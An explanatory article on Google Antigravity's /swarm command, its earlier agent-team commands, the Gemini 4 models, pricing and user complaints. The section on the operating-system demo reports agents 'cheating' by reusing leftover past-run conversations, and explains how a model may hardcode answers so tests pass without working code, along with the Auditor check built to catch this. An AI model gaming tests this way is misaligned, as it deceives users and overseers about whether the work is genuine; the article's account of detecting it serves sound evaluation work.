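# Google Antigravity's /swarm command: teams of coding agents launched from one prompt

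## What Antigravity is and which models it runs

The /swarm command is a feature of Antigravity, Google's software for writing programs with AI agents. A user types the command with a description of a large job, and Antigravity starts a swarm, a team of named agents that divide the job, work on the parts at the same time and post messages on a shared board. An agent called a verifier checks the results. Google's documentation page, *Swarm (/swarm)*, defines the command similarly. Google released /swarm in November 2026 as a preview, an early version that people can use while Google is still developing it.

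### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large amount of text. The model by itself can only output text, so if someone asks a chatbot to fix a bug, that person has to paste the new code into the right file, run the program, copy any error message back into the chat and ask again.

An agent does most of that work. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026), a tutorial for programmers, describes the agent as a loop around the model, with tools to read and edit files, run commands, search the web and operate a browser. Antigravity sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, such as a call to open a particular file. Antigravity carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation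 back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs a decision from the user.

Copes teaches the tool by having the agent build a small web page that calculates a runner's pace from a distance and a finish time. Suppose the page gives the pace only per kilometre, and its owner asks the agent for a switch to miles.

The agent first lists the files in the project, reads the one that calculates the pace and the one that draws the page, and looks for existing tests (short programs that run the code on known inputs and check the output against the right answer). It then makes a plan, which for a request this small may be a few lines: add a conversion, add a button, write a test for the new figure. Then it edits the files.

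The loop is most useful in testing. Suppose the new test uses a run of 10 kilometres in 55 minutes and 54 seconds. That is just under nine minutes per mile, so the page should show 9:00. It shows 8:60 because the code rounds the leftover seconds up to 60 and never carries them into the minutes. A chatbot would learn this only if the user ran the code and reported the result. The agent receives the failed test as more text in the conversation, changes the code to round the total before splitting it into minutes and seconds, and runs the tests again. It can then open the page in a browser and click the button.

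The last step is the owner's review. Antigravity shows which lines the agent added and removed, and the owner keeps the changes or asks for different ones. The agent may also leave records for inspection, which Google calls Artifacts. Real Python's reference entry *Google Antigravity* says these include plans, walkthroughs, screenshots and browser recordings.

Review still matters after the tests pass, because the tests may be poor. If the agent had tested only a run of exactly 50 minutes, the page would have shown the correct pace of 8:03 per mile, every test would have passed, and the rounding bug would have remained.

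The files stay on the user's computer and the commands run there, but the model runs elsewhere. Copes points out that Antigravity sends the prompts and the relevant code to Google's servers, or to those of the AI company Anthropic if the user has picked one of its Claude models.

### Commands, subagents and worktrees

A slash command is an instruction, beginning with a slash, that the user types into the message box like an ordinary request. Google's documentation lists more than two dozen of them for Antigravity. Some start small tasks, such as /plan, which has the agent write a plan before it changes the code. Others, including /swarm, start much more work. The /goal command keeps an agent going until the task is done, /boost runs repeated rounds of solving and checking on one hard problem, and /teamwork starts a team of agents on a project that may last hours or days.

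An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do one side task and report back. In the running example, the main agent might send a subagent to find every place in the project that displays a pace. The subagent would read through the files and return a short list, so the main agent wouldn't have to read them. A worker has a wider role than a subagent. It is a swarm member responsible for its own piece of the job, and it posts on a board that the rest of the team can read.

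Several agents working in one project can easily interfere with each other. If one agent is halfway through renaming a function while a second runs the tests, the second will see failures unrelated to its own work. If both save the same file, one may overwrite the other's changes. Git, the standard program for recording the history of a body of code (a repository), offered a remedy before coding agents existed. It can create a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository in its own folder, for each agent to edit and test in. A person or an agent still has to merge the copies afterwards, and incompatible edits to the same lines will conflict at that point.

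An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps it takes on one task. For the switch to miles, the trajectory includes the reading, the plan, the first edit, the failed test, the repair and the second round of tests. A swarm produces many trajectories at the same time.

All of these steps use up quota, the amount of model use that a subscription allows in a given period. The agent calls the model again at every turn of the loop, so even a failed test uses quota, and a team of agents uses it much faster than a single agent does. In a Google blog post of 12 November 2026, *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, the Antigravity team presented /swarm as a tool for "massive, multi-worktree engineering tasks". The team wrote that for everyday features and debugging, running several agents on a top model at every step slows the work down and "burns frontier quota". The team therefore does not recommend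 /swarm for a job like the switch to miles.

### From code editor to platform

Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 as a free public preview for macOS, Windows and Linux. It was a code editor with an agent that worked alongside the user and a built-in manager for running agents. At launch, users could choose Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026) describes this first version as a competitor to Cursor, an already well-known AI code editor.

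Version 2.0 followed on 19 May 2026 at I/O, Google's yearly developer conference. *Google Antigravity 2.0* (2026), a news report on a press briefing, quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as saying that Google was turning Antigravity into "a platform to develop and manage teams of autonomous AI agents". The emphasis on teams was a bigger change than the word "platform", which Google had used for Antigravity from the first day. To support that emphasis, Google demonstrated agents building an operating system.

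According to *Antigravity 2.0* (2026), mcp.directory's guide to the release, Antigravity went from one product to four: a new desktop app, a command-line tool, a kit for programmers who want to build their own agents, and the original editor. People work with agents in the app, the command-line tool and the editor, whose names are easy to confuse.

The desktop app, which Google calls Antigravity or Antigravity 2.0, has no code editor. It grew out of the agent manager in the original product. A sidebar lists the user's projects with the conversations under each. Copes describes starting a task, checking on it from time to time, approving what needs approval and running several conversations at once. The app has two layouts. The one for software engineering shows worktrees, changed lines and a card for each subagent, while the one for research and writing hides Git, the terminal and the code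 changes. Both use the same agent and models.

The editor is now called the Antigravity IDE (integrated development environment). It builds on Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and keeps the agent in a side panel. It suits people who want to write part of the code themselves and see each file as it changes.

The command-line tool, Antigravity CLI, runs in a terminal, a window where the user types commands and reads text. The user starts it by typing "agy". Google's *Accelerating Development with Antigravity CLI*, a training exercise for developers, describes it as a lightweight way to use the same core features, including edits across many files and a history of past conversations. It replaced an older tool, Gemini CLI, which Google retired for consumers when it released version 2.0.

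The future of the editor, Antigravity's original product, is in some doubt. In May, the mcp.directory guide described it as on a "quiet deprecation track", meaning that Google was preparing to drop it without saying so. Google's website still listed the editor among its products in November, along with extensions that bring the agent into other companies' editors. But Copes, whose guide dates from late November, sees Google putting most of its effort into the app.

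### The Gemini 4 models

Antigravity still lets users pick a Claude model, but the releases around /swarm concern Gemini 4, the generation of models Google introduced in autumn 2026. Google released four of them in seven weeks and named each after a chemical element. Kavukcuoglu signed all the announcements.

- Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the four, is a model for practical coding, office work in companies and defence against cyberattacks, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on 30 September and which Google opened to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October with a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).
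- Gemini 4 Carbon is the model that Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called Google's strongest, for cybersecurity and for "long-horizon" work (jobs that take a great many steps), and its general release came on 10 November with Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).
- Gemini 4 Hydrogen, out on 12 November, is a fast and cheaper model for everyday tasks and routine agent work, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, described it.
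- Gemini 4 Neon, out on 18 November, is for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

A small group of cybersecurity defenders got access to Carbon in late October, before its general release. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that consumers who want to use Carbon in Antigravity need Google's AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. Hydrogen arrived in Antigravity with Orchestrator, a model menu option that switches between Hydrogen and a stronger model such as Carbon within a single trajectory.

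These descriptions are Google's own, and they cover what each model is for, not how well it performs. They also overlap, since Argon, Carbon and Neon are all meant for demanding programming work. The models' names don't reflect their ranking either. Hydrogen, the light model, is named after the lightest element, but Carbon is the strongest model even though carbon is lighter than neon and argon. Two outside sources give a rough order for three of the four models. Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026), a Japanese report, ranks Neon second to Carbon in performance, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, a software directory entry, places it between Carbon and Hydrogen.

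## Google's earlier agent teams, May to October 2026

Almost six months before Google released /swarm, it showed a team of Antigravity agents building an operating system from one prompt. That day, it offered customers the same team through a command called /teamwork-preview. By September it had also documented /boost, a smaller command for single hard problems.

Google (2026) described the 19 May demonstration in *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)*, a blog post by the Antigravity team. The post distinguishes synchronous work, in which a person follows the agent and corrects it along the way, from asynchronous work, in which the person hands over a task and comes back for the result. Google argued that an agent's habits, such as how long it thinks and whether it takes unnecessary steps, matter in synchronous work because someone has to sit through them. In asynchronous work, it argued,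 only the model's intelligence matters, even if developers have to put more effort into organising the agents. This argument leaves out cost, which the same post treats as a serious limit on what customers could do with the system.

### An operating system from one prompt

Google asked the agents to write an operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Google wanted it to run FreeDoom, a free game based on the 1993 shooter Doom. The agents had to write a kernel (the core that shares out the processor and memory among programs), a filesystem for storing data, and drivers for the screen and keyboard. Google reported that the system worked and that its staff could play Doom on it.

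The job used 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model that Google added to Antigravity the same day. At Google's developer prices, the calls would cost $916.92. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) quotes a message on X in which Google said the job took 12 hours.

That is about 21 calls a minute, or one every 2.8 seconds, and about 165 calls per subagent. These averages give an idea of how much the system did without a person, but they don't show how many agents were working at once, which depends on how long each call took. About one call was in progress at any moment if the average call took 3 seconds, or about 11 if it took 30 seconds. Agents can also be busy without calling the model, for example while a program compiles.

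mcp.directory concludes from the same numbers that the agents mostly took turns, but its reasoning is circular. It treats each call as lasting three seconds, so 15,314 calls in a row would take about 12.7 hours. But three seconds is the average gap between calls, found by dividing 12 hours by the number of calls, so multiplying it by the number of calls gives roughly 12 hours however many agents were running.

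Google's post on X called the subagents "parallel", but 93 is probably the total for the whole run, since the system replaced some agents as it went. The figure of 165 calls also doesn't show how much the number varied between agents. Google gave no breakdown, but an agent that writes and repairs a driver probably makes many more calls than one that reads a finished change.

The cost depended heavily on reusing text. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Google counted 339 million input tokens, and more than 2.6 billion tokens in total, including the model's output, thinking and "cache reads". A cache read is text from an earlier call that Google's servers have kept in processed form, and it costs less than new input. Agents need many cache reads because Antigravity resends the whole conversation at every step.

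About 2.2 billion of the 2.6 billion tokens must have been cache reads, by a rough calculation. The newsletter thepromptfactory (2026) gives Flash's launch price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. At that price, the 339 million input tokens would cost about $509, and the remaining $408 would buy at most 45 million tokens of output and thinking.

The system came "from a single prompt" in the sense that the user typed one prompt and gave no further guidance. But according to Google, the agents' instructions for working as a team ran to many thousands of lines. The $916.92 doesn't include the staff time spent on those instructions or the cost of earlier runs.

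Google said the operating system couldn't do floating-point arithmetic (the usual way computers calculate with fractions), use hardware acceleration or isolate programs from the rest of the computer. It also said the code was not as good as experienced developers would write. Google noted that many computer science students build a basic operating system and that plenty of examples are public, so the model may have learned from them.

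The post says that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, couldn't do the job, which suggests that the newer model made a difference. However, it doesn't report an attempt by a single agent with the same model and budget, so we can't tell from the demonstration how much the team contributed.

### The seven roles

Google gave each subagent one of seven roles, with its own goals and limits.

- The Sentinel deals with the user. It turns the request into a clear brief, starts the project manager and watches over the run, but makes no technical decisions.
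- The project manager splits the job into milestones, starts other subagents and combines their reports. It never writes code or runs builds. Google called this role the Orchestrator, but it has nothing to do with the model option that Google released under that name in November.
- The Explorer studies the requirements and the logs of earlier work, then writes a strategy for the project manager.
- The Worker writes the code, builds it and runs tests. Unlike a worker in a swarm, it is a subagent.
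- The Reviewer reads the Worker's changes and looks for design mistakes, unusual cases that the code doesn't handle, and places where it no longer fits the other parts of the program.
- The Critic tries to make the code fail and looks for gaps in the tests.
- The Auditor investigates whether the solution is genuine.

Google didn't publish a record of how a single task moved through the team, but the roles suggest how the agents would handle one, such as the filesystem. The project manager would make it a milestone and start an Explorer to write a plan for arranging files on the disk. A Worker would then turn the plan into code and test it. A Reviewer might notice that the filesystem reports errors in a form the kernel doesn't expect, and a Critic might fill the disk and discover that the next save destroys an existing file. The project manager would receive both reports and start a Worker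 to make the repairs.

This arrangement centred on the project manager. The post mentions reports, strategies and progress files, but no shared channel like the board in a swarm.

Separate roles can help because an agent that checks its own code may repeat the wrong assumption that caused the error. mcp.directory argues that many copies of one Worker would share blind spots, while agents with different aims are more likely to disagree and find bugs. That is plausible, but all seven roles ran on the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the model was wrong about how a keyboard driver should behave, the Reviewer and the Critic could easily have made the same mistake.

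### Keeping the team going for hours

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The project manager's conversation grows with every report, so on a long job it would eventually fill the window. Google solved this by replacing the project manager before that happened, a method it called self-succession.

The project manager counted the subagents it started. When the count reached a limit, it wrote the full state of the project into files, stopped its background tasks and started a new subagent with the same goals and permissions. The old project manager then shut down, and the new one continued from the files. This handover can happen as often as the job requires. Its weak point is that the files may leave out something the new project manager needs. For example, if the old one records that it chose one design but not why it rejected another, the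 new one may waste time on the rejected design.

Agents can also get stuck, for example in an endless loop or while waiting for a program that never finishes compiling. One stuck agent could hold up the whole team. To prevent this, the subagents wrote to progress files, and a scheduled task regularly checked when each file had last changed. If a file had gone too long without an update, the Sentinel restarted the subagent. This check would probably miss an agent that kept updating its file without making progress.

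### How Google caught the agents cheating

The first time the team produced a complete operating system, it finished suspiciously quickly. Google found that the agents had used conversations from past runs, which its staff had forgotten to clear, so the run was not evidence that the agents could build the system from scratch. Google added what it called "anti-cheating measures and guardrails", ran the task again, and presented the operating system from the new run.

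Google called the episode cheating, but its post doesn't mention any instruction against reading old conversations. The agents had access to earlier attempts at the same task, and using them was an efficient way to finish. Google's test setup was at least partly at fault.

The post then explains one safeguard in detail, the Auditor, which deals with a different shortcut. When a task is too hard, a model may write code that passes the tests without doing the job. In the running-pace example, an agent could pass the test that expects 9:00 per mile with code that returns "9:00" for exactly that distance and time, but the page would still be wrong for other runs.

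The Auditor looks for this kind of fake by static analysis, examining the code without running it to find fixed answers and empty shells that imitate a working feature. Once the project manager had marked every milestone as finished, the system forced a final audit before the Sentinel could notify the user.

According to mcp.directory, Google created the Auditor because of the copied conversations. Google's post only partly supports this. In it, Google promises to explain its anti-cheating measures and later describes the Auditor. But an old conversation may contain real, working code, and the checks in the post wouldn't obviously catch an agent that copied it. Clearing the old conversations is a more direct remedy. Google published no figures on how often the Auditor catches fakes or wrongly flags genuine code.

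### AlphaZero and other projects

Google wanted a second task that was closer to research, so it asked the agents to reproduce AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The agents wrote the training software, trained a neural network through self-play on Google's specialised AI chips, and made an app that lets people play against the network.

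Google called it a "light, playable version" and said that it needed minimal human input. The same software could run small training jobs on a local machine or larger ones, for a 9-by-9 board, across many chips. Google took this flexibility as evidence that the agents had not just repeated code from memory. This is weak evidence, since programmers have published their own versions of AlphaZero for years. Google didn't report in the post how well the program plays or what the project cost, although it concluded that agents could do complex machine-learning engineering "at a fraction of the traditional cost".

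The team also built a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform. Google described all of them as usable starting points that fell short of commercial products in scale and security.

### The release as /teamwork-preview

Customers could try the same system from the day of the announcement by typing /teamwork-preview. Google labelled it a research preview and limited it to the $200-a-month version of its AI Ultra subscription. Google had just cut that plan's price from $250 and added a $100 Ultra plan, according to mcp.directory's guide to Antigravity 2.0. The $200 plan had 20 times the usage limits of the Pro plan, and the $100 plan had five times.

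Even the larger allowance was small for a team of agents. The model calls made for the operating system would have cost more than four months of the subscription, and Google warned that users would exhaust their weekly quota "within a couple of tasks", possibly halfway through the first. Google recommended buying extra credits and staying with Gemini 3.5 Flash, because other models would lead to "a particularly hefty bill". If a team ran out of quota, the user could buy more credits and type "Continue" to resume where it had stopped.

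The agents followed the permissions the user had already set for the project. They ran on the user's own computer, which had to stay awake for the whole job, so a user could leave a team working overnight but couldn't close the laptop.

Google admitted that it hadn't yet designed a suitable way for people to follow such a team. Antigravity used the same screens for a short supervised task as for one that ran unattended for hours. In the post, Google also asked whether agent teams would lead developers to test and verify their code less, but it did not answer the question.

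The restriction to the $200 plan lasted just over two weeks. On 4 June, Varun Mohan (2026) of the Antigravity team announced on X that all paid plans now included the command. Mohan wrote that users had built impressive projects with teams of more than 100 subagents, and warned that the command "can consume lots of tokens". The warning mattered more to the new users because they had smaller allowances. Under the limits from May, a task that used half a week's quota on the $200 plan would have used two weeks' worth on the $100 plan.

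Google (2026) reported on 31 August that it had updated Teamwork, the framework behind the command, and combined it with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It said the agents had solved seven open problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof the agents verified in the proof checker Lean. They had also built a processor simulator that could start a small operating system and whose timing was within 0.71% of real hardware. Other agents had sped up two open-source programming libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash.

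These results are easier to judge than the operating system. Lean checks every step of a proof, and anyone with the hardware can compare its timing with the simulator's. But the results are still a selection of successes, and Google didn't say how many attempts failed.

The command was still a preview in mid-October, when *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes* (Fraga, 2026) presented it to Brazilian readers as a tool for programming, translating websites and making 3D models. By 13 November, when Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* reported further results, Google was calling it simply /teamwork.

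### Complaints from users

Some customers had a much worse experience than Google's posts suggest. The most detailed complaint comes from Desmack, a user of Google's developer forum, in the discussion *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, which ran until early June. At first the command was missing from Desmack's account, despite an Ultra subscription. Another user suspected that Google had overlooked the recent split of Ultra into two plans. When the command appeared, Desmack tried it on a difficult refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The code ran language models across a computer's main processor and graphics chip.

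The team produced about 50 Markdown files and used a large number of tokens. Desmack wrote that it spent most of its time running excessive tests and "second-guessing itself", and that it made no meaningful progress on the refactor. Desmack then gave the same instructions to Antigravity without /teamwork-preview, and Antigravity started some agents and completed the work.

The team's design may partly explain this. Its agents relied on files to pass on strategies, record progress and hand over to successors, so a long run would leave many documents behind. Three of the seven roles existed only to check work. On a task that one agent with a few helpers could manage, this checking and writing would add cost without much benefit. Desmack asked for a setting to put the files in a separate folder and for a more compact file format to save tokens.

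This is one person's account of one task. Two runs of the same agent on the same instructions can go differently, and Desmack didn't report repeating either attempt. The account is a useful example of how a team can fail, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

Other users couldn't start a team at all. Several reported the problem that summer in a forum discussion titled */teamwork-preview command not working*. According to an error message one of them posted, Antigravity could find no valid model for the subagents. That user had tried two settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another said the command had worked three days earlier and then suddenly stopped.

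A reply, apparently from Google staff, thanked the users and said the feature was still in preview. It asked them to send a report through the app's feedback menu with the server log attached, but offered no explanation or fix.

### How /boost works

Google added /boost for problems that are hard but too small to justify a large team. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, describes it as a leaner version of /teamwork for everyday programming. Cornelißen dates both commands to 13 November, but Google had already documented /boost alongside /teamwork-preview by September.

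The documentation page, Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)*, describes the method as "deep multi-agent reasoning loops" and divides it into three phases:

1. Goal and strategy formulation
2. Parallel execution and verification
3. Synthesis and delivery

One use Google lists is fixing race conditions, which are bugs that depend on which of two operations happens first. Suppose an online shop has one pair of shoes left, and two customers order it at almost the same moment. Both orders check the stock before either reduces it, so the shop sells the same pair twice. An ordinary test may never reveal the bug, because it places one order at a time.

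In its first phase, /boost might set the goal that two simultaneous orders can never sell the same pair, and choose possible repairs. One repair could make the second order wait until the first finishes, and another could let both proceed but reject the second if the stock has changed. In the second phase, agents could work on these repairs at the same time and test each with thousands of overlapping orders. A repair that fails would go through another round. In the third phase, /boost would combine the findings and deliver a solution to the user.

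Google also recommends /boost for algorithmic problems, difficult refactoring and finding the root cause of a fault. The refactoring Desmack gave to /teamwork-preview might therefore have been better suited to /boost.

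## The release of /swarm with Gemini 4 Carbon, 9 and 10 November 2026

Google announced /swarm on 10 November 2026, the day it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public. The command also appears in the release notes for Antigravity 2.31.0, which are dated 9 November. Most press coverage was about the model, with a sentence or two on /swarm.

### From a restricted model to a public release

Cybersecurity defenders got Carbon in late October through a restricted programme called Fairwind. According to Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, Fairwind still offers a specialised version with fewer of the guardrails that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Giving defenders early access makes sense for a model that Google promotes for cybersecurity, because they can fix some flaws before attackers use it to look for them.

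Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog, has two entries dated 9 November. Version 2.30.0 added the simpler layout for research and writing. The heading for version 2.31.0 lists /swarm first, followed by a font size setting, plugin views that open beside a conversation, and a requirement that the browser agent ask before it downloads a file. The summary under the heading covers all of these except /swarm.

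This entry is weak evidence that people could use /swarm on 9 November. Releasebot first recorded it on 11 November, after the public announcement, so the original heading may not have included the command. Google also releases some features gradually. It began rolling out Antigravity's voice mode with version 2.29.0 on 3 November and reported the rollout complete only with version 2.30.0.

At 16:00 UTC on 10 November, Kavukcuoglu announced that Carbon was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A companion post, Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026), came out at the same time. The Antigravity team announced "Gemini 4 Carbon and /swarm (preview)" on its own blog, and on 12 November Google wrote that it had introduced Carbon and /swarm together earlier that week.

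### How Google described the command

Google described /swarm differently to different readers. The general announcement emphasised convenience. TecStudio's *Google libera Gemini 4 Carbon ao público e apresenta recurso de enxame* (2026) describes the idea as turning one instruction into a coordinated team that can divide up a longer task. The Antigravity team emphasised the size of the job, which it called massive. In the documentation, Google concentrates on how the agents divide and check the work.

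The Antigravity team's description sets a much higher bar for using /swarm than the general announcement, which could lead readers to try it on any request that seemed long. The documentation adds the verifier, which does the checking in Google's definition. This detail is easy to misreport. Franzen, for example, wrote that the agents "check one another's work", which sounds as if they review each other.

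Together, the descriptions suggest that a team can handle projects too large for one agent, that working in parallel saves time, and that the verifier catches mistakes. They include no figures to support any of this, and they don't give a typical swarm's size, running time or quota use.

The "preview" label leaves Google free to change, restrict or withdraw the command. Google widened access to /teamwork-preview within weeks, but left faults in it unexplained.

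The older command's name included the label, so users saw it whenever they typed the command. The new name is /swarm, and the documentation's list of commands shows it without a label, so a user who missed the announcement might not realise the command is unfinished.

Antigravity itself was also changing quickly. Releasebot lists 15 versions between 7 October and 9 November, and by the start of December Copes was using version 2.35.1. The swarms users described in launch week may therefore have worked differently from those started three weeks later.

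### Who could start a swarm, and with which model

Google released Carbon to all paying developers and businesses through its API (which lets other software use the model) and its Gemini service for companies. Consumers needed an AI Ultra subscription to use Carbon in the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode and Antigravity. Franzen gives the US prices as $99.99 a month for Ultra 5x and $199.99 for Ultra 20x, which has higher usage limits. According to TecStudio, Google hadn't said whether Carbon would come to cheaper plans or the free version.

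/swarm was apparently available to more subscribers than Carbon was. Google's documentation reportedly lists the command for both AI Pro, the cheaper plan, and AI Ultra. If so, a Pro subscriber could start a swarm, but its agents would have to run on a model other than Carbon.

Argon is the most likely candidate because Google opened it to consumers in October. This is an inference from the rules for Carbon, and Google may restrict the choice further, as it apparently did with /teamwork-preview.

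The same /swarm request could produce very different work for an Ultra subscriber using Carbon and a Pro subscriber using a weaker model, so a successful Carbon swarm is poor evidence of what a Pro subscriber can expect.

The plans also differ in how much work they allow. If the ratios from May still apply, as the names Ultra 5x and Ultra 20x suggest, a swarm that used a tenth of a week's quota on Ultra 20x would use two weeks' worth on Pro with the same model. A model that uses less quota would reduce the difference, but a Pro subscriber would still have much less quota to spare for a failed attempt.

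### Carbon's price and the advice to use Argon

For subscribers, using Carbon counts against their quota, while developers who use the API pay for each token. Google set an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November, with both rates doubling on 1 December.

Franzen compares Carbon's price with that of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before. Carbon cost a quarter as much per token at the introductory price and half as much after the increase. These ratios imply Fable prices of $8 and $40. The table applies these prices to an invented job in which a team of agents reads 100 million tokens of new text and writes 5 million, excluding cache reads.

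| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 | about $94 |
| Carbon, until 30 November | $2 | $10 | $250 |
| Carbon, from 1 December | $4 | $20 | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1,000 |

The last column assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. Franzen and TecStudio both warn that a model with a low price per token can still cost more to finish a task, and Franzen adds that retries and human corrections add to the cost. Carbon would cost more than Fable if it used more than four times as many tokens at the introductory price, or more than twice as many from December.

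The same reasoning applies to Google's own models. At its December price, Carbon costs more than five times as much per token as Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's fast, cheap line. The higher price is worth paying for a task that Flash would fail or repeat many times, but not for one that both models would finish at the first attempt.

This helps explain why Google still recommended Argon for most programming and office work. TecStudio reports that Google presented Carbon as the model for heavier reasoning, such as complex multi-step programming and open-ended scientific research. TecStudio took this as advice to save Carbon for demanding requests.

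For the switch to miles in the running-pace example, either model would probably understand the failed test and fix the rounding, so the stronger model would have little advantage. If the agents are moving a large online shop to a new database, however, a bad decision about how to store orders could spoil hundreds of later edits, and a model that reasons better at the start may save far more than it costs.

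Google launched /swarm together with Carbon, but advises that most programming jobs need neither. In a swarm, the choice of model affects the cost of every agent that uses it. Ten equally busy workers on an expensive model use quota roughly ten times as fast as one.

### Press coverage and the first users

The first press reports appeared too soon after the release to be tests of /swarm. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) appeared in the same minute as Google's posts. Franzen's article followed six minutes later. TecStudio, which based its report on one by The Verge, published after 16 minutes. Franzen gave the agent teams only one sentence, but mentioned a video review of Carbon by Sam Witteveen, who had early access to the model.

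TecStudio paid more attention to the new command, putting the swarm in its headline and calling the coordination of agents a concrete promise for long tasks. It was cautious mostly about Carbon's benchmarks, noting that companies can choose results that favour their own products. The next day, Keverenge reported on the wider access to Carbon and listed Antigravity as one of the places to use it. These reports are useful evidence of what Google released and at what price, but they don't show how well a swarm works.

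Google published the first usage figure on 12 November. In its post on Hydrogen and Orchestrator, the Antigravity team wrote that "tens of thousands of swarms" had started "in just a couple of days". Taken literally, that means at least 20,000 swarms, or about seven a minute if spread evenly over 48 hours.

The figure shows that /swarm was available to many people and that they were curious enough to try it, but not how many tried it. Perhaps 20,000 users tried the command once each, or 2,000 tried it ten times each. Failures can raise the figure, since a user whose swarm gets stuck may start another for the same job.

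Google also didn't say how many swarms finished, how many ran out of quota, or how often users kept the code. The Antigravity team wrote that the swarms were working on "the hardest problems", but didn't break down the tasks. In the first two days, many users were probably just trying out the command, and some may have given it only a small job. The share of swarms whose changes users accepted would be a much better measure of success, especially if Google compared it with the share for single agents on similar tasks.

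On 30 November, Google published *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), which presents an account by Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, of how autonomous agents and the Gemini 4 models are changing everyday programming. Google's summary of the article doesn't mention swarms. It emphasizes everyday work, whereas the Antigravity team recommended /swarm for massive projects.

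Meanwhile, users on Google's developer forum complained about more basic problems. According to the title of one discussion, active on 25 November, Argon was stuck on "working" and Neon stalled on medium and long tasks, while Hydrogen still worked. According to the title of another, active on 4 December, Antigravity quota on the AI Pro plan had been running out several times faster since 1 December because of a caching fault and heavy use of the Claude quota.

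The second complaint is probably unrelated to the increase in Carbon's price, although the dates match. The increase applied to developers who pay per token, and the Pro plan didn't include Carbon. A caching fault is a more plausible cause. If Google's servers stopped reusing cached text from earlier steps, each new step would count as mostly new input and use much more quota.

Neither title mentions /swarm, and each discussion had only one or two replies, so they are weak evidence about swarms or about how many people had these problems. But the same faults could be worse for a team, because other agents may have to wait for a stalled worker's part of the project, and a caching fault would raise the cost of every agent.

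## How a swarm works, from prompt to checked code

When a user types /swarm and describes a job in an ordinary Antigravity conversation, that conversation becomes the coordinator, the agent that divides the work and briefs the others. Besides the workers, board and verifier in Google's definition of the command, a swarm reportedly has a monitor, which acts when the team stalls, and rules for how members contact each other.

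The following example is invented, including its messages and figures. A runner keeps a training log in a text file, with one run on each line, such as "3 November, 10 km, 55:54". The runner asks for a program that reads the log and shows the pace of each run. The request includes a command-line tool, tests and a guide. The project is small so that the steps are easier to follow. One agent could easily do it all, and Google recommends swarms for much larger projects.

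### Dividing the job

The coordinator first has to find pieces that different agents can work on at the same time. The program needs a parser, which is code that reads text and picks out the date, distance and time. The command-line tool uses the parser's results, the tests check both the parser and the tool, and the guide explains the tool. If each worker waited for the piece before its own, the swarm would be no faster than a single agent.

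Programmers usually solve this by first agreeing on the interface, here the format in which the parser outputs each run. Once the workers have that format, one can build the tool using a few made-up runs while another writes the parser.

Each worker has a name that starts with @ and describes its part of the work, such as @parser, @api-tests or @docs. The coordinator in the example starts six workers.

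| Worker | Piece of the job | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| @parser | Code that reads the log | Nothing |
| @samples | Sample logs, some with deliberate mistakes | Nothing |
| @api-tests | Tests that call the parser directly | The form of the parser's results |
| @cli | The command that prints the paces | The form of the parser's results |
| @cli-tests | Tests that run the command and check its output | A working command and the sample logs |
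| @docs | The guide | The final form of the command |

The coordinator then writes a brief for each worker. For example, it might tell @parser: "Read each line into a date, a distance and a time. Edit only the parser folder. Post the field names before you write the rest." The folder limit keeps @parser out of the other workers' files, and posting the field names first lets @cli and @api-tests start before the parser is finished.

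A worker may have little information about the job beyond its brief and the project's files, so an omission in the brief can cause trouble later. This brief leaves out how the runner writes times of more than an hour. The coordinator may have missed this case because the only line in the request shows a run of under an hour.

The coordinator can also add or remove workers during the run. It might remove @samples when the sample logs are ready, or add a worker if the runner turns out to have old logs in a different format. A new worker has to read the relevant code before it can help, so adding one near the end may slow the team down.

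A swarm reportedly has about one verifier for every two to four workers, so six workers need two or three. The coordinator in the example starts two, which brings the swarm to ten agents, including the coordinator and the monitor.

### One shared folder or a worktree each

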